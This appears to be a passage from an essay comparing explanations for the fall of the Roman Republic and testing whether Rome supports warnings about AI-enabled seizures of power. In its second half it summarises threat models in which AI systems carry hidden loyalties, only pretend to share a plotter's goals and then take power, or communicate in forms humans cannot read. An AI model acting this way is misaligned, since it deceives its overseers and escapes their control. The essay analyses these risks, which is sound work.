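Brunt himself stressed that conscription continued, so his explanation doesn't depend on the Marian reforms, but it does assume that soldiers were poor enough to risk a civil war for a farm. François Cadiou challenges that assumption in a 2018 book whose French title means "the imaginary army", and which Devereaux treats as essential reading. If Cadiou is right, the legions of the last century BC were not made up mainly of propertyless men. A small farmer conscripted for six years might still have wanted more land badly, but he had a farm to go home to, so the old picture of soldiers loyal only to their general doesn't fit him.

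The soldiers' conduct also suggests that their loyalty was conditional, and that a general could lose an army he had led for years if he asked too much of it or paid it too late. Lucullus won repeated victories in the East, but in 68 and 67 his men refused to go on. Cinna's troops killed him in 84 when he tried to ship them across the Adriatic to fight Sulla. Even Caesar's veterans mutinied in 47, demanding their discharge and the rewards he had promised.

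A narrower claim still holds. Soldiers followed a commander against the state when they had served with him for a long time, expected him to reward them and thought his enemies in Rome threatened that reward. Uncertainty over which side was the lawful government made the decision easier. None of this required a professional army. Devereaux adds on ACOUP that generals had always promised their men the property of the defeated, and that the civil wars differed only in that the defeated were Romans. After Sulla's confiscations, any soldier in Italy knew that winning a civil war could bring him a farm.

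### One party's victory

Ronald Syme focused more on the leaders than on their soldiers. In *The Roman Revolution* (1939), he described the fall of the Republic as the victory of one party and the replacement of a ruling class. Hölkeskamp quotes his view that under every form of government "an oligarchy lurks behind the façade". Syme held that twenty or thirty men dominated politics at any time, through marriages, friendships and exchanges of favours. Octavian's party destroyed its rivals in the civil wars and took over their offices and much of their property.

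Syme used prosopography, the study of a group through its members' careers and family ties. His evidence is strongest for the years after Caesar's death. Cornelius Balbus, a Spaniard from Cádiz, became the first foreign-born consul in 40 BC, and Marcus Agrippa, Octavian's best general, came from a family so obscure that ancient writers remarked on it. Such promotions broke sharply with the practice of the Republic's last generation, when, by Hölkeskamp's figures, more than 80 percent of consuls had consuls among their ancestors.

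Later historians have undermined Syme's account of politics before the wars. Scholars who used his method often inferred that two families were allies because their members had intermarried or held office together, and some traced the resulting factions over generations. Meier and Brunt showed that politicians did not form such durable blocs. Fergus Millar, Syme's student, objected that even a nobleman had to compete for votes, and that the assemblies that elected him also made the laws. Millar classed the Republic as a kind of democracy. Most of his critics reject that label but accept that voters mattered.

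Syme's explanation also has a logical gap. If an oligarchy stands behind every government, its presence cannot explain why the Republic failed. Roman nobles had competed for office for centuries without leading armies against each other. Syme shows convincingly who gained from the civil wars, but the new ruling class was largely a result of those wars, so it cannot be their cause.

### A working system and an avoidable war

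Erich Gruen's *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974) reverses the usual order of cause and effect. It argues that Rome's institutions still worked in the decades before 49 BC and that civil war destroyed them. Voters went on choosing consuls from the established families, courts tried powerful men, and the Senate and assemblies kept making laws. Politics was rough, but it had been for a long time. In Gruen's view, Caesar and his opponents blundered into a war that most of the political class did not want.

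A vote late in 50 BC is evidence that the civil war was avoidable. Appian reports that the Senate voted 370 to 22 to make both Caesar and Pompey give up their commands, but the presiding consul dismissed the meeting and neither man disarmed. With a different consul presiding, war might not have broken out in January 49 BC.

The same vote can also count against Gruen, because nearly the whole Senate wanted peace and could not impose it on two generals and a handful of their allies. The lack of consuls at the start of 53, and again in 52 until Pompey became sole consul, is also evidence against him. Gruen also has to explain why Caesar's army crossed the Rubicon with him. Two leaders who misjudge each other start a civil war only if their troops are willing to fight fellow citizens, and Roman troops had been willing since 88.

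Gruen warned against reading the collapse back into the years before it. Romans in 55 BC did not know what was coming, and historians who do know tend to see signs of it everywhere. John J. Reilly, reviewing the book in *The Long View* (2019), doubts that this argument is as strong as it looks and appeals to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a historian starts out thinking the Republic of 50 BC was equally likely to be fragile or robust, and that a fragile republic would collapse in half of all such confrontations and a robust one in a tenth. The collapse then makes fragility five times as likely as robustness. The collapse is therefore evidence of fragility, but this result depends on two guessed rates of collapse, and Gruen and his critics disagree about those rates.

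Montesquieu had already taken the opposite view from Gruen's. He wrote that if Caesar and Pompey had thought like Cato, other men would have thought like Caesar and Pompey. Rome did have a supply of ambitious generals, from Sulla to Octavian. But Pompey sent his army home in 62 BC when he could have marched on Rome, so the commander's character made some difference.

### Several republics, or a slow change

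Harriet Flower doubts that there was a single Republic to fall. In *Roman Republics* (2010) she divides the period into six successive republics, with unstable intervals between some of them. In her account, the traditional republic of the nobles ended in 88 BC. Sulla then built a new one that relied on written rules and law courts rather than debate and consensus, and it lasted only until about 60. On this view, historians would ask why the old order had failed by 88 and why Sulla's replacement was so weak, rather than why a system four and a half centuries old broke down in 49.

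Her scheme fits the violence of the 80s better than Gruen's does, but the number of republics depends on what one tracks. The tribunes lost most of their powers in 81 and regained them by 70, while consular elections continued through both changes. A chapter in *How Republics Die* describes Pompey's arrangements in 52 as yet another "new republic", but adding more divisions does not by itself explain why any one version failed.

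Robert Morstein-Marx and Nathan Rosenstein go further and drop the metaphor of a fall. In a 2006 essay that Lane quotes, they argue that it leads people to look for one catastrophe, whereas the state was "transformed incrementally and for the most part imperceptibly" into the one Augustus led. Roman usage supports them, since people kept calling the state the *res publica* under Augustus and after him. Morstein-Marx and Rosenstein find the first reasonably clear description of the new system as a monarchy in Seneca, in the mid-first century AD. *Res publica* does not unambiguously mean the former system until Tacitus, some fifty years later.

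Modern historians also have trouble dating the Republic's fall. Lane lists Caesar's victories of 48 and 45, his dictatorship for life and his murder as candidates, alongside the more usual choice of some point under Augustus.

It is hard to accept that all of this happened "imperceptibly", because Romans clearly noticed the proscriptions. In the late 50s BC, before Caesar crossed the Rubicon, Cicero wrote that the Romans kept the *res publica* in name but had long since lost the thing itself. He had lost much of his own influence by then and may have confused his decline with Rome's, but he was already drawing the distinction between name and substance that Morstein-Marx and Rosenstein think came later. Their account is most persuasive for the decades after Actium, when the violence had stopped and the legal changes came one at a time.

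### What evidence could decide between them

Some of these explanations are compatible. Long overseas commands could have made civil war possible, the failure to pay veterans could have made it attractive to soldiers, and a blunder could still have started it in 49 BC rather than 45. The explanations conflict on a few matters of fact: how well the institutions worked between 70 and 50, how poor the soldiers were, and whether senators rejected workable reforms.

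Cicero's letters, which run from 68 to 43 BC, make the political explanation the best documented. They cover the politics that Gruen and Syme studied, including elections, trials and Senate meetings, sometimes day by day. But Cicero was a senator writing mostly to men of his own class, and he says little about what the soldiers Brunt studied owned or wanted. No legion's records survive from the Republic to fill the gap, so historians argue about the troops' poverty using passing remarks and what generals promised them.

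The evidence is worst for the years when the decisive change probably took place. Between 133 and 88 BC, Romans went from clubbing a tribune to death to marching an army into the city. Livy's books on those years survive only as short summaries, and the fullest narratives, by Appian and Plutarch, were written much later. To test Meier's claim against that of Vervaet, Dart and Rafferty, a historian would want to know what senators said to each other when they rejected a reform, but for most of this period nobody knows.

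Even with better sources, historians would have only one case to study. In Rome the long commands, the doubling of the citizen body, the demand for land and the first political killings all came within a few decades, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. Comparison with another republic might help, but the publisher's description of *How Republics Die* presents Rome as the only long-established popular government to have collapsed from internal causes. That claim depends on counting Rome as a popular government at all. The volume's reviewer in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* was struck by how many unique and accidental factors contributed to the Republic's end, and by how poorly its fall fits modern models of democratic decline.

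## Does the Roman case support warnings about AI and power?

Few writers on AI discuss the fall of the Roman Republic at length. Those who mention Rome mostly use it for something other than a warning about human leaders.

### Who uses Rome, and for what

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, pairs thirteen ways that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) could cause a catastrophe with cases from history. It groups Julius Caesar with Napoleon and Genghis Khan as a strategist, whose legions made senators choose between accepting him and risking civil war. It uses the Praetorian Guard as a warning about hired protectors. The Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax when he tried to discipline it, then auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus. In these comparisons, the AI corresponds to Caesar or the Guard, and humanity to the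 senators or emperors who lost control of them.

The Guard's record has a different meaning for a question about human rulers, because the threat of being killed by his own guards was one of the few limits on an emperor's power. Guards who always obeyed would remove both the danger the essay describes and this limit. Gupta (2026) notices the same conflict in *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire*: the more reliably AI follows human instructions, the more easily people can use it against each other.

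Gupta writes about the risk that people will willingly hand over so much reasoning and decision-making that they lose the ability to do it themselves. He looks at how the Romans delegated thinking, politics and war. Greeks supplied most of Rome's doctors, tutors, architects and secretaries, and he thinks this served the Romans well as long as law, the army and the magistracies stayed in Latin hands. The harm came later, when scholars in the West could no longer read Greek and lost touch with the texts. He expects AI agents to communicate more and more in forms that no human can read.

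In one of his examples, the early emperors relied on Greek administrators who were enslaved or otherwise dependent on imperial favour. These administrators were probably the closest Rome came to a workforce with singular loyalty, one that obeys a leader rather than the law or the institution. Even so, two of Claudius's freedmen, Narcissus and Pallas, built up huge fortunes and power of their own. Later emperors gave such posts to knights, who had careers and reputations to protect.

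Two heads of companies that build AI have also spoken warmly of Roman autocrats, though neither was talking about AI. UnHerd (2023) reported that Elon Musk replied "Perhaps we just need a modern day Sulla" to a post about foreign kings paying Roman senators. Mark Zuckerberg said of Augustus that "through a really harsh approach, he established two hundred years of world peace", and asked what the trade-offs were, according to a *New Yorker* profile quoted in Business Standard. Both remarks are too slight to be evidence of either man's plans.

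### The argument about human leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how a person could use AI to seize a state. They base their argument on modern coups and the likely abilities of advanced AI, and do not make the analogy to Rome.

Warnings about AI and power are based on the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. All of these people have some power to refuse. AI that could do their jobs might be loyal to one leader alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

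AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order the systems that design the next generation to build in a hidden allegiance, which each generation would pass on until some of these systems controlled weapons. The third danger is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

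*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains a shorter version of the argument. A dictator needs a coalition of supporters, who can desert or overthrow him. An automated army and police force would free him from needing them.

Adding the Roman history to these arguments produces a chain of four claims:

1. Whoever commands loyal force can override the law.
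2. AI could supply such force without the consent of soldiers or officials.
3. Surviving institutions would neither prevent the change nor reveal it.
4. The result would last.

### Can loyal force override the law?

In Rome, military force could override lawful authority. Sulla, Caesar and Octavian each marched on the city or into Italy against the wishes of the lawful authorities, and each ended up making the law. The Senate had its best chance to restore the Republic in AD 41 but lost it when its own soldiers deserted.

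But these men took great trouble over legality, which would be odd if force had been enough. Sulla marched as an elected consul, and Octavian and his partners had a tribune propose the law that created their office. They probably did this because their soldiers were citizens, who were readier to fight for a commander with some claim to be in the right. So the law did restrain Roman generals, mainly by affecting what their soldiers would accept.

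Force also had limits that are missing from the first claim. Caesar commanded the legions, but a group of senators still killed him. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, but only where they kept other forces from intervening. Sulla met no other army in 88 BC, whereas Caesar had to fight for years after crossing the Rubicon. Pompey disbanded his army in 62 BC when he could probably have used it. The Roman record supports the claim that a general with loyal troops *can* override the law, but it is weaker evidence of how often he will try.

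### Would AI remove the need for consent?

The warning depends most on this claim, and Rome offers no direct evidence for it, because every Roman general led men who could refuse. The history does show that generals needed the consent of the rank and file, whom military robots would replace. Sulla took the city even though all but one of his senior officers deserted him. But when ordinary soldiers refused, Lucullus had to stop his campaign, and Cinna's men killed him.

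Forethought gives several reasons why such robots might obey one person. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces and can demand obedience on that basis. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to human operators, and generals may be reluctant to let a machine overrule them. In a war scare, an army might deploy systems before these questions are settled.

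One objection is that engineers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this and expects pressure for it. If it worked, it would be a firmer check than Sulla's officers were. But people disagree about what is legal during a coup. In 88 BC, Sulla and Marius could both claim the eastern command lawfully, so a machine trained only to follow the law would have had no clear answer about which of them to obey. Forethought raises the same problem for a modern constitutional crisis and doesn't resolve it.

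The AI might also fail to obey the plotter. Forethought accepts that a leader could stage a coup with systems that only pretend to share his goals and might then take power themselves. That risk should make a plotter hesitate, but it would do little to reassure the rest of the country.

Even a fully automated army would need someone to build and supply it, and suppliers already dispute the terms. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the AI model Claude from its supply chain. The Pentagon had made that decision after Claude's developer, Anthropic, refused to relax contract terms against using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive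 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

A company that can build a refusal into every copy of a model can do part of what Sulla's officers tried to do. It can also misuse the same control, which is why Forethought counts company executives among the most likely plotters. AI would probably reduce the number of people who must agree to a coup from thousands to a few dozen or fewer. Whether it could reduce it to one depends on how far AI has also replaced the engineers and inspectors.

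### Would surviving institutions prevent or reveal it?

The Principate is very good evidence that institutions can survive for centuries without preventing one-man rule. It is weaker evidence that surviving institutions would hide the change. Cicero complained before the civil war that Romans kept only the name of a republic, and the proscriptions were public. Senators under Augustus knew that he controlled the legions, and they went along because they had careers under him and no army of their own. If Rome is a guide, people living through an AI-enabled seizure of power might well see it happening but have no safe way to object.

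Many modern states have protections that Rome lacked, including written constitutions, a free press and courts that can strike down laws. All of them still depend on people to carry out decisions. Forethought worries that a leader could replace those people with loyal AI, even in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. Governments also have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce ordinary laws against his opponents in great detail and ignore his friends' offences. He would not need a new law, and the method would resemble Augustus's habit of combining old powers in new ways.

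The Augustan pattern may be a poor forecast in another respect. Augustus kept the Senate because he needed its members' work and had reason to fear them if he shut them out. A ruler with AI administrators and guards would have neither reason. In Forethought's scenario of an executive coup, the head of state eventually dissolves the legislature. Such a ruler might therefore find republican forms useful only while he was gaining power.

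### Would it last?

Rome's system of one-man rule lasted for about three centuries, but most of its rulers died violently. The Roman case therefore supports the claim that one-man rule can become very hard to reverse, which writers on AI call lock-in, but not the stronger claim that one particular person could stay in charge.

Forethought bases the stronger claim on what AI might be able to do. Coup leaders could replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems and set those systems to pursue their goals far into the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse add surveillance and lie detection, which could identify opponents early. If these capabilities worked, they would remove the main causes of an emperor's death, and with them the way Rome got rid of Caligula and Nero.

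A mortal ruler would still face the problem of succession, which was also a weak point of the Principate. With machines, someone would have to decide whom they obey after the ruler dies. If control could be transferred smoothly, whoever ran the transfer procedure would be a threat to the ruler while he lived. If it could not be transferred at all, the machines might keep carrying out his wishes after his death. Roman history doesn't help to choose between these outcomes, so the claim that AI could make a regime permanent has to be judged on technical grounds.

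### Where the comparison breaks down

Opposing legions in the civil wars had much the same training and weapons, and commanders won through money, generalship and the ability to keep soldiers loyal. Rome is therefore a poor precedent for the danger of one group having exclusive access to advanced AI. If one group did gain a large technical lead, it would have an advantage that Caesar never had, which makes the warning more serious. Advocates of a race to build superintelligence assume that the winner would have a decisive military advantage over other states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, on that assumption, the company, project leader or agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over its own country.

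Katzke and Futerman assume this advantage for the sake of argument, but note that rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually. Rome would then be a better guide, but a worrying one, because Pompey and Caesar were roughly matched, as were Octavian and Antony, and the balance between them led to war. Forethought wants developers to share advanced AI widely so that different groups can restrain each other. The Roman experience suggests that it matters who those groups are. Legislators and auditors could use good AI to expose a plot, but generals with private AI forces might go to war with each other.

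Another difference is that Roman soldiers could bargain with their generals. They demanded land, mutinied and changed sides, and a general who lost their support could lose everything. A leader whose machines obeyed without reward would not face that risk. This makes the AI case look worse, but it also makes the Roman civil wars less useful as a model of what would follow.

The pace of change is harder to weigh. Rome took 45 years to get from the killing of Tiberius Gracchus to Sulla's march, and nearly 60 more to reach Actium. This gave Romans many chances to repair the system, which they missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and legislatures would still work at their old speed. A modern state would then have fewer chances to correct a mistake. But Rome's long decline also accustomed its soldiers to political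 violence. Forethought observes that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect their comrades to be too. A fast crisis would begin with that loyalty and trust intact, which would help prevent a coup for as long as human soldiers did most of the fighting.

Rome was also a slave-holding oligarchy. Slaves, women and most provincials had no vote, and provincials had little reason to defend a Senate that sent governors to tax them. Far more people have something to lose if a modern democracy falls, and they can strike or refuse to cooperate. This difference weakens the warning more than any other, at least while the state needs its citizens' work. Forethought thinks AI could make strikes ineffective by doing the strikers' jobs. It also compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can neglect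 its people without losing its income.

People choose Rome as an example because they know how it ended. But Rome also had about 85 traditional dictatorships without one attempt to seize the state. A case picked for its ending can show that something is possible and help explain how it happened, but it can't show how likely it is. Forethought's figure of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 offers broader evidence, but it leaves out failed attempts and leaders who never tried.

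### How the lesson depends on the cause

The lesson of Rome for AI also depends on why the Republic fell. If Montesquieu was right to blame long commands over distant armies, the remedy is to divide control and limit its duration. Forethought's proposal that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup rests on the same reasoning, and Roman history supports it fairly well.

Brunt's explanation is harder to apply to AI. If the Republic fell because the Senate left veterans to depend on their generals for land, the state could have solved the problem by providing the land itself. Military AI doesn't need land, so a government couldn't secure its loyalty that way. The government would have to control how developers train the systems and who can change them afterwards.

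Syme would look at the party around the leader. Octavian needed men like Agrippa, who rose with him and kept their gains. A leader who could later replace his allies with AI would have less to offer them, because they could not count on keeping a share of power. If they understood this in time, they would have a strong reason, which Agrippa never had, to refuse to help him.

The dispute over reform matters to anyone drafting safeguards. Meier thought the Romans had no alternative constitution in mind. If he was right, it would be worthwhile to work out rules for military AI before a crisis. Vervaet, Dart and Rafferty think the elite understood its options and resisted them. If they are right, reformers would need both good proposals and the power to enact them over the opposition of people who benefit from having no rules.

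Gruen's account makes Rome the weakest precedent, since he thinks the institutions were working until a war that most senators did not want. It still has a practical lesson, which is that a few people can act in a crisis before anyone stops them. For example, a consul dismissed the Senate after it voted for both generals to disarm.
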